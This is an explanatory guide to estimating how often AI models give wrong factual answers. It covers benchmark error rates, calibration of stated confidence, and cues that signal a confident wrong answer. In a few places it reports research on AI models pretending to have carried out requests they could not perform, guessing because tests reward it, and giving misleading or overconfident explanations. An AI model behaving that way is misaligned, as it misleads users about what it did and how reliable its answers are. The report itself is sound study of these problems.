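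These numbers don't measure error rates in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and they tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. They also gave the models no search or other tools. Most everyday questions are easier, and many assistants can search, so everyday error rates should usually be lower. However, the test tells the model to answer only if it is confident. Users rarely say that, so a model may guess more often in ordinary conversation, which would raise its error rate.

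Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. That is close to the maximum, because about 3% of the test's answers are thought to be wrong. On the harder questions in *HalluHard*, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate from about 60% to about 30%. Many of the remaining errors were details missing from the cited source, even though the source was real and looked relevant.

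The AA-Omniscience figures are more useful for choosing a model than for predicting its error rate on a report. A user choosing a model should look at the results for their own subject. At launch, the top models in the six subject areas came from three companies, and some models with high scores for general ability did badly on factual reliability.

### What raises or lowers the base rate

Few benchmarks cover local history, so the user has to start from the nearest published figure and adjust it. Five features of a question can guide the adjustment. Some are backed by good evidence, and others are closer to rules of thumb.

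How much people have written about the subject probably matters most for our user. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write about each of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, sorted by Wikipedia page views. They broke each response into individual claims and checked them against Wikipedia. For GPT-5, 74% to 88% of claims about popular subjects were supported, compared with 50% to 63% for rare ones. The true gap in accuracy may be smaller, because Wikipedia has little on rare subjects and some unsupported claims about them may be true.

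Rare subjects also share names more often. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, and a village can easily share its name with one in another county. When asked about a school in one village, a model that confuses the two may give the correct date for the school in the other.

A subject's popularity doesn't affect every model in the same way. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much of the known information about a subject a model could produce, and how much of its output was right.

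| Model and measure | Least popular | Middle | Most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, share of known facts produced | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4, share of its statements that were right | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, share of known facts produced | 26% | 28% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, share of its statements that were right | 51% | 51% | 63% |

GPT-5.4 could say less about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, but what it said was almost as accurate. That is reassuring for someone who wants a general description, because the model can leave out what it doesn't know, but less so for someone who wants a particular date, which the model has to give, decline to give or guess. Our user asked for particular facts, so the more relevant warning is that GPT-5.4 could say less about obscure subjects.

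Reliability also depends on how recent the subject is. A model learns from text collected up to a cutoff date, but its knowledge may become sparse long before then. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance for facts after the second quarter of 2021, although its reported cutoff was December 2023. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods. It also describes a model that gave health guidance based on outdated thresholds without warning that they might have changed. A cautious rule is to treat the last two years before the stated cutoff as poorly documented, and not to rely on the model for later events unless it has searched.

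Some questions depend on facts that only the user has. If the user asks what the parish council's unpublished minutes say about the school, and hasn't supplied the minutes, the model can only decline or guess. The base rate of correct answers is then close to zero for anything specific. People overlook this. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, examined programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that had no access to the web or files and no memory of earlier sessions. They found 450 conversations in which the user seemed to assume that it had at least one of these abilities. The assistant clearly refused in only a minority of them, and in some it pretended to have done what the user asked. Many current assistants have these abilities, but this varies with the product and its settings,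 so the user should find out what theirs can do.

Search can help a great deal, as the figures from Fan and colleagues show, but only if the answer is somewhere the model can find it. Thousands of pages give the date of a national election, while the year the school closed may be on one page or none. For sums, a sensible rule of thumb is to trust a model more when it runs the calculation as code than when it just states a result.

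When a model doesn't know a fact, search helps more than extra thinking time. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested five open models on 791,060 obscure facts in Arabic and English. In each language, each model failed to show knowledge of 67% to 93% of the facts. When the models reasoned about facts they didn't know, they reached a wrong answer at least 98.8% of the time. The best commercial models are stronger and probably know more of these facts, but there's little reason to expect any model to reason its way to a date it never learned.

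The last feature is the number of steps. If each step is 95% likely to be right and a single mistake spoils the result, a five-step answer is right 0.95⁵ = 77% of the time and a ten-step answer 60% of the time. This rule of thumb assumes that errors are independent and that the model never catches its own mistakes, so it may underestimate the accuracy of models that check their work. Fan and colleagues found a similar problem in long conversations, where errors became more common in later turns as models built on their earlier mistakes.

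### Building a test set of 20 questions

If a kind of question comes up often, the user can measure the base rate directly with 20 such questions whose answers they already know from a source other than the model. Monperrus (2026), in *MonperrusBench*, similarly tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could spot any mistake. But results on a researcher's biography wouldn't help our user much with questions about villages.

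For the local claims, the user could take dates from a plaque on the church, a box of old parish newsletters or their own family's papers. They should choose all 20 questions before seeing any of the model's answers, because otherwise they may be tempted to keep the ones that produced entertaining mistakes. They should ask each question in a new conversation, in their usual wording, with search on or off as it was when they collected the claims. They should also decide beforehand what counts as right, such as whether 1984 is close enough to 1985, and count refusals separately from wrong answers.

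A mixed set of 20 questions would have the same problem as the single average. If the user has time for only one set, it should cover the kind of question they are least sure about, here the local claims.

Twenty questions give only a rough estimate of a model's error rate. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of the model getting all twenty right would be (1 − *p*)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.14, so a perfect result is still compatible with a true error rate as high as about 14%. The table gives the corresponding upper limits for other results.

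| Wrong answers out of 20 | Error rate in the test | The true rate could be as high as (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 5% | 22% |
| 2 | 10% | 28% |
| 6 | 30% | 51% |

To bring the upper limit down to 5%, the user would need 59 questions with no errors. A model with a true error rate of 5% will make at least one mistake in 20 questions about 64% of the time, so one wrong answer is no reason to abandon it. The test is best at revealing large differences. A model with a true error rate of 30% would answer all 20 questions correctly less than once in a thousand tries.

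The facts people know are often the better-documented ones, so the model may do better on the test than on the questions the user needs to ask. A longer test won't fix this bias. Drawing questions from private papers and local memory reduces it, though probably not completely.

### Base rates for the 40 claims

The rest of the example assumes that the user's base rates are 95% for the 30 well-documented claims and 70% for the ten local or rare ones. The first is close to the 95.1% that GPT-5 scored on short factual questions with search. The second is a little above GPT-5's results on rare subjects in the RiDiC experiment, and it matches the 30% error rate that Fan and colleagues found for Claude Opus 4.5 with search. A stronger model could do better on both groups, but the second rate could easily be below 70% for a village with almost no presence online.

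| Kind of claim | Number | Base rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well documented | 30 | 95% | 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 |
| Local or rare | 10 | 70% | 10 × 0.30 = 3.0 |
| All claims | 40 | 89% | 4.5 |

These estimates replace the illustrative figure of eight errors used earlier. If the errors are independent, an actual number anywhere from two to seven would be unsurprising, and the chance that all 40 claims are right is about 0.6%. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that has mistaken the village for its namesake could get several of the local claims wrong at once.

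A quarter of the claims account for two-thirds of the expected errors. A user who applied the overall rate of 89% to every claim would expect only about one error among the ten local ones instead of three. The user will revise both rates as they learn which answers were right.

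## How far to believe a model's own statement of confidence

The base rates of 95% and 70% describe groups of claims, so the user can't tell from them which of the ten local claims are weak. To help find the weak ones, the user can ask the model how sure it is of each claim. The model's stated confidence is usually too high, but answers given with lower confidence tend to be wrong more often.

### Why models guess

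*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to both main stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a very large body of text. This works well for spelling, where regularities separate correct from incorrect, but badly for birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a person's birthday was not in the training text, the model has no way to tell the true date from the 364 false ones.

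"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that writing true statements is, in a sense, harder than sorting true statements from false ones. Suppose a model has to sort a mixture of half true statements and half plausible errors. Its error rate when writing statements will be at least about twice its error rate when sorting them. If it can only guess at a set of birthdays, it will missort half the statements about them, and nearly every date it writes will be wrong.

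For facts like birthdays, the share that appear exactly once in the training text sets a rough minimum for a pretrained model's error rate. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed. The year a village school closed is the same kind of fact, and the training text may mention it once or never.

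A model could still avoid the error by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training, the stage in which companies refine the pretrained model, because most tests reward it. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, compared with 0 for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

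They propose telling the model about a penalty for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, then an answer with probability *p* of being right earns on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 75%, the penalty is 3 points.

| Chance that the answer is right | Average score, no penalty | Average score, 3-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
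|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

The net score in AA-Omniscience, which subtracts one point per error, corresponds to a threshold of 50%.

A user can set a confidence threshold by asking the model to answer only if it is, say, more than 75% sure. This is worth trying, but it can work only as well as the model can estimate its chance of being right. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

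### Internal confidence and stated confidence

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, the probability it assigns to the letter A is a form of internal confidence in that answer. If the user asks how sure it is and it writes "95%", it generates that number the same way it generates any other text, and the number may not match the internal probability.

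The best-known early study is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022). *Confidence Bench*, by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), cites it as early evidence that models can express calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. But Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI charts showing that GPT-4's internal probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) and less so afterwards. Their explanation is that pretraining directly penalizes a model for putting too much or too little probability on a piece of text, so it tends to correct simple miscalibration. Reinforcement learning has a different objective, so that correction can be lost.

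Most people who use commercial models can't see the internal probabilities, so they have only the model's stated confidence, which often varies very little. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, collected ten answers per question from three small open models on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was high for wrong answers too.

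One of these models was then trained with a reward for accurate confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC didn't improve. The training moved the model's stated confidence closer to its average success rate but didn't make it better at telling which answers were wrong. On the harder of two mathematics tests, its success rate was 39.1% lower than on the easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

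Wang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model can learn only from the confidence numbers it produces during training, and it rarely produces low ones. When they first trained the model on examples spread across the whole confidence range, the later training improved both calibration and discrimination. Developers may therefore be able to fix much of the problem, but users have to work with the model as it is.

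### What the measurements show

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times. With each answer, the model had to state the probability that it was right, from 0 to 100. The prompt explained that 25 meant guessing among the four options. A quarter of the questions involved spatial reasoning and a quarter calculation. Another quarter asked for exact words from well-known texts, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book. The rest were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question also took the test.

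The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the Brier score each participant would have received by stating their own overall accuracy as their confidence every time.

| Participant | Right answers | Brier score | Score for stating overall accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
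| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Someone who guessed at random and stated 25% each time would score 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. The last five models in the table did worse than that, but the comparison is harsh because a guesser is right only a quarter of the time and scores well by saying so. The last column is a fairer test of whether the stated numbers were useful. There, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse than a single fixed number. The other four were within about 0.03 of it in either direction, and the best models beat it easily.

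The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. Its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.086, compared with 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6, but that difference is small enough to come from variation between runs, and their Brier scores were equal to three decimal places. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro show more clearly that models with similar accuracy can differ in calibration. Both got about 69% of the questions right, but Sonnet's Brier score was 0.145 and Gemini's was 0.213 (lower is better).

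The results on the unknowable questions are encouraging for our user. The better models usually stated about 25% confidence on these and were right somewhat more often than that, so they could often recognize a question that depended on facts they had no access to. But the prompt made this easier by naming 25 as the number for a guess, and a request about a village school contains no such hint. All of these models are older than today's leading ones, which may do better.

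### Agents and long tasks

Many users now give a model a folder of documents and tools for searching it. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six companies' models this way with 41 questions, each asked three times, about an invented collection of financial documents. The model either received only the documents it needed or had to find them in the full collection. It had to state its confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer.

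Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers in the 90–100 band, with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 put 97 answers in that band, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. The table gives the results for the full collection and leaves out a few answers that came without a number.

| Model | Answers at 90–100 | Average confidence in that band | Right in that band | Answers below 90 | Right below 90 |
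|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 118 | 98.4% | 81% | 5 | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81 | 93.5% | 89% | 37 | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 85 | 93.1% | 92% | 37 | 57% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 76 | 94.0% | 93% | 47 | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | 99.0% | 80% | 11 | 9% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 101 | 97.4% | 78% | 22 | 55% |

High confidence means different things from different models. In the top confidence band, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max were almost calibrated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.2 were wrong about a fifth of the time. But with every model, answers with confidence below 90 were much more likely to be wrong than answers above 90. Qwen3.8-Max's scores were especially useful for spotting likely errors, because it gave lower confidence to 47 answers and 27 of those were wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol gave lower confidence to only five answers, so most of its errors came with high confidence.

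The true gaps between confidence and accuracy are probably smaller than the measured ones. Sánchez audited the automatic grader and found that it had rejected some correct answers because of how they were written, such as a date in an unexpected format. There were also few questions, and three attempts at the same question aren't three independent tests. The comparison is good evidence that models differ, but it's a poor basis for ranking the companies.

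Confidence can also change during a task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten models about 500 software problems, with up to 70 tool calls (such as running a command) for each. After every call, they asked the model for its probability of eventual success. All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models grew more so as they worked, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem. The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, but also rose slowly on problems they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

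An agent's rising confidence as it works is therefore not evidence that the work is going well. Asking about its confidence after it finishes may be more useful. Several of the Sonnet models became much better at telling success from failure when Barkan and colleagues asked them to reflect on the finished work and give a final estimate.

Another of their experiments tested whether experience of failure would help. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, and chose the contracts so that half were beyond the model's ability. The models could see their earlier results and had instructions to learn from them. The models' average estimates of their chance of success stayed above 50%. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, learned to turn down more contracts and earned more as a result.

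The models accepted or declined in line with the probabilities they stated, which suggests that the numbers are meaningful. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made reasonable decisions based on estimates that were too optimistic. The people who answered film questions with AI's help also made estimates that were too optimistic.

### Turning a stated probability into an observed rate

If a model's stated probabilities are too high but still rank its answers in roughly the right order, a user can correct them using past results. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a worked example. In August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each,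 then spent about three weeks trying to settle them, using web search, computation and several copies working in parallel.

Eight of the 100 problems had been settled before the model gave its probabilities, and five others had faulty statements. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, with computer-checked proofs. This is a remarkable mathematical result, but the model's forecasts were very poor. Its stated probabilities averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved only 10.3% of the problems.

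| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

To convert a stated probability, the user finds its band and reads off the observed rate. A stated 72% becomes about 18%, and a stated 55% becomes about 5%.

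The formula from the first section shows how much this could help. The overall success rate contributes 0.103 × 0.897 = 0.093 to the Brier score. The bands give a calibration error of about 0.267 and a credit for discrimination of about 0.010. The total is 0.093 + 0.267 − 0.010 = 0.350, very close to the 0.351 that Khaitan and colleagues report. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25. Replacing each stated probability with the observed rate for its band removes the calibration error and lowers the score to about 0.083. That figure is slightly optimistic because it tests the correction on the same problems that produced it.

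The original numbers were still useful for choosing problems. The AUROC was 0.714, so a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. If a mathematician had time for only 17 of the 87 problems, a random choice would include fewer than two of the solved ones on average, while the 17 that the model rated at 75% or more included four. The numbers didn't need correcting for this purpose, because choosing the highest-rated problems depends only on the order of the ratings.

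The upper bands contain too few problems for their success rates to be reliable. Three successes out of eight are compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 69%, and the single problem in the top band is almost no evidence. Merging bands gives more reliable figures. The model solved 6 of the 26 problems it rated at 70% or more (23%) and 3 of the 61 it rated lower (5%). Even these figures overstate the evidence, because some of the problems were closely related. One argument settled two of them and another settled three, so the nine solutions came from about six separate ideas.

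The model also chose the problems and kept only those it rated at 50% or more, so the table doesn't cover lower ratings, and the model might behave differently on problems someone else chose. Khaitan and colleagues add that they didn't hold effort equal across problems. If the model worked harder on the ones it had rated highly, the ranking would have looked better than it was.

A table like this also doesn't carry over to other kinds of questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on several sets of questions. Their stated confidence averaged 88% and they were right 79% of the time, but the direction of the error depended on difficulty. The models were overconfident on hard logic problems from a law school admission test, and most were underconfident on easier science and reading questions. People show the same pattern,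 probably because accuracy falls more than confidence does as questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues asked models to predict the age at which a person would die and to state the probability that the prediction was within a given margin. They worked out the true probability from official life tables. When the margin was one year, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%. When the margin was wide, they tended to be underconfident. Over the whole test, the reasoning models were very well calibrated, with an average confidence of 53.5% against a true 54.2%, while the other models stated 66.5% against 52.8%.

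Any correction to a model's stated confidence has to come from questions like the ones the user is asking. Applying the conjecture table to election dates, for example, would absurdly turn a stated 85% into 37.5%.

### The scale used in asking

How a model is asked for its confidence also affects the number it gives. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for their confidence on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's responses, so the scale looks more precise than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right.

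They then varied the scale and measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, after adjusting for the model's ability at the task. A score of 1 means the confidence ratings capture all the available information, and 0 means they capture none of it.

| Model | 0–5 | 0–20 | 0–100 | 60–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
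| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The scale from 0 to 20 worked best for all three, as it did for the other models that Dai and Wang tested. The gain over 0–100 was small for GPT-5.2 and larger for some weaker models. Starting the scale at 60 made the ratings clearly worse, because the models bunched them even more tightly near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. On one set of questions, Dai and Wang also asked GPT-5.2 to play the role of a calibrated forecaster, which made almost no difference.

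A scale from 0 to 20 is therefore a reasonable choice, and multiplying the rating by five turns it into a percentage. The tests covered only questions with short, definite answers, but most of the 40 claims are of that kind. Using the same scale throughout probably matters more than which of the two better scales the user picks, because a record that mixes scales is hard to interpret.

### Asking about the 40 claims

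The user should ask for a number on each claim separately, after the model has given its answer. A single rating for a whole paragraph doesn't show which claims are weak. The request can be short, as long as it explains the ends of the scale: "How likely is this to be right, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 20 (certainly right)?" A number is also clearer than a word such as "probably", which people interpret differently. The user should keep the wording, the model and its search setting the same each time.

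The user can measure the observed rates with the test set of 20 local questions from the previous section. The user asks for a rating with each answer, sorts the answers into bands and counts how many in each band were right. Twenty questions are enough for two bands at most. Suppose the model rates 12 answers at 18 or more and gets 10 of them right, then rates the other eight lower and gets four of them right. It then rates six of the 10 local claims in the report at 18 or more.

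| Rating out of 20 | Right in the test | Observed rate | Local claims in the report | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | 10 of 12 | 83% | 6 | 1.0 |
| 0–17 | 4 of 8 | 50% | 4 | 2.0 |
| All | 14 of 20 | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |

The expected number of errors is still three, as the base rate of 70% implied, but two of them are now likely to be among the four lower-rated claims. A user who took the ratings at face value would expect at most 0.6 errors among the six highly rated claims, since a rating of 18 means a 90% chance of being correct.

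These rates are rough because there are so few answers. The true rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 95% in the upper band and from 22% to 78% in the lower one, so the two could even be equal. The user should therefore rely on the ranking first, checking the four lower-rated claims more closely, and treat 83% and 50% as provisional until more results come in. If the model gives nearly every claim the same rating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the financial documents, there is no ranking to use and the base rate remains the best estimate.

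The 30 well-documented claims need less work. Their base rate is 95%, and models can be underconfident on easy questions, so a rating of 17 on an election date is no reason to lower its probability to 85%. But if the other 29 claims all got 19 or 20, the date may be worth a second look.

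## Recognising a wrong answer that sounds confident

The user now has a rating for each local claim, and four of the ten look more doubtful than the rest. The next step is to examine the answers themselves. A feature is a useful warning only if it appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Many features people rely on, such as length, fluency and a friendly or confident tone, fail this test. Better signs of error are contradictions, answers that change between attempts, sources that don't support the claim and precise figures with no traceable origin.

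### How well people can judge from the text

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge whether a model's answer is right by reading it. They gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Some people saw multiple-choice questions, ranging from school to professional level, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2. Others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o mini. Most participants knew little about the multiple-choice subjects, so they had to judge mainly from the text.

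The researchers also recorded each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations that the models wrote without special instructions. In the second, 179 people read explanations of different lengths that began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". The rows for matched wording in the table below come from the second experiment.

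| Measure | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, people reading matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC, model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC, people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
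| AUROC, people reading matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, without the squaring used earlier. On the multiple-choice questions, people's calibration error was at least about twice the model's, mostly because people were overconfident.

The choice of questions may explain part of the overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low internal confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. A participant who expected 85% would have judged the model's general accuracy correctly and still looked overconfident. This explanation applies less to PaLM 2, which got about half the questions right in both the full set and the selection.

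When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of about 0.59, where 0.5 is chance). The models' internal confidence separated them much better, so the explanations left out information about how reliable the answers were. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not measurably better at spotting errors in it.

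*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found a similarly small difference in a newer experiment on labels that show how reliable a chatbot's answer is. People gave right answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a right answer would be rated above a wrong one only about 55% of the time.

### Length, fluency and tone

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words in all. People were more confident in the answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUROC, which measures that ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version.

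Our user could easily make the same mistake. If the model adds two sentences about falling pupil numbers and a county reorganisation, the school's closing date may seem better supported, even though those sentences could describe almost any village school that closed. Extra text helps only if it contains something the user can check against another fact.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators became less able to recognise errors as answers became more fluent and plausible. It suggests that people use tone, fluency and length as shortcuts for judging expertise, especially when they are short of time. These work reasonably well with human writers, because someone who writes clearly about a subject has often studied it, but a language model can write just as clearly about a school it has no information on.

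A confident tone also tends to raise trust, although some readers react against it. In an experiment with 24 participants at Aalborg University, people found a chatbot more credible when it answered confidently, and more often chose it as their main source of information. But some became suspicious when it sounded too sure and couldn't support what it had written, and others found it more honest when it admitted uncertainty. Missing support was a reasonable cause for suspicion, but the tone alone was weak evidence.

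In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found that a warm chatbot made people more likely to agree with its wrong answers. People kept relying on the chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools. Some participants always checked its answers and others never did, so the decision to check depended more on the person than on the answer.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar studied the effect of a conversational style in an experiment with 477 people, who thought they were trying a new AI health assistant (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Each person submitted one question and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when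 the claim was absurd.

Liao and Sundar also varied what participants could do about their doubts. Some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check the information, some had to click it before continuing, and some had no such option. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, not among those who just saw the icon. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked.

People who chose to click the button may have been more doubtful from the start, so the button may not account for all of their doubt. The experiment also used only false information, so it shows that a conversational style makes errors more believable, but not whether it makes people worse at telling errors from correct answers. The style might raise belief in both equally. Either way, it makes sense for users to ignore the style, for example by copying each claim into a plain list, without the friendly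 introduction and supporting prose, before judging it.

### When a hedge is worth reading

People respond sensibly to hedges. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, participants were least confident in answers that included "I am not sure" and most confident in those that included "I am sure". But the researchers had told the models which phrase to use regardless of how likely the answer was to be right, so the phrases gave no evidence of whether an answer was right until the researchers matched them to the models' internal confidence.

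The researchers matched the wording to the model's internal confidence after collecting the ratings. Each person had seen one version of each explanation, and the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to fit. For GPT-3.5, "I am not sure" fit an internal confidence of 65% or less, "I am somewhat sure" fit anything above 65% and up to 75%, and "I am sure" fit anything above 75%. Among the ratings they kept, people's AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and their calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15.

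The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data, which makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it was. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, GPT-3.5 had an AUROC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20, still better than with ordinary explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and less formulaic wording gave similar results. The evidence that people can use honest hedges is therefore fairly good, although nobody in these experiments used a chatbot that hedged honestly throughout.

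However, better judgement of the model's answers didn't lead to better final answers. Participants in the multiple-choice experiments also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose something else, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change this, because people who doubted an answer still didn't know the right one. Unlike these participants, our user can look the claim up.

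An ordinary chatbot's "probably" may or may not reflect its internal confidence. The user can check by marking the hedged answers in the 20-question test set and seeing whether they were wrong more often than the others, as with the numerical ratings. If they weren't, the user can ignore the hedges.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model is. One is that people who compare responses during training tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so the model learns to write persuasively. The other is that a model writes its explanation after committing to an answer, and each new piece of text has to fit what came before. An explanation written this way is more like an argument for the answer than a record of how the model reached it. These experiments don't directly support either idea, but both are reasons to treat a good explanation as weak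 evidence that the answer is right.

### Contradictions

A contradiction is one of the few signs of error that a reader can see without knowing the subject. One question Steyvers and colleagues used was what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common immediately after the first hits the second and sticks to it. The right answer is velocity, since they are moving together.

In one version, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure the answer was velocity, then gave a different option as correct. Anyone can see that something is wrong there. In another version, it was "sure" the answer was velocity because velocity is conserved in collisions. Only a reader who knows some physics would notice that this reason is false, because momentum is conserved, not velocity. Velocity was still the right answer, so a flaw in an explanation is a reason to check the answer but doesn't prove it wrong.

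*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) tested how explanations, inconsistencies and sources affect people's reliance on a model's answers, in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies or when the model gave sources, which is better than trusting all answers less.

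MIT Media Lab researchers who studied deliberately misleading AI explanations report that noticing logically invalid statements could help people tell when an AI system is deceiving them. They recommend teaching logical thinking. Mistakes may differ from deliberate deception, but a reader can check both for invalid steps.

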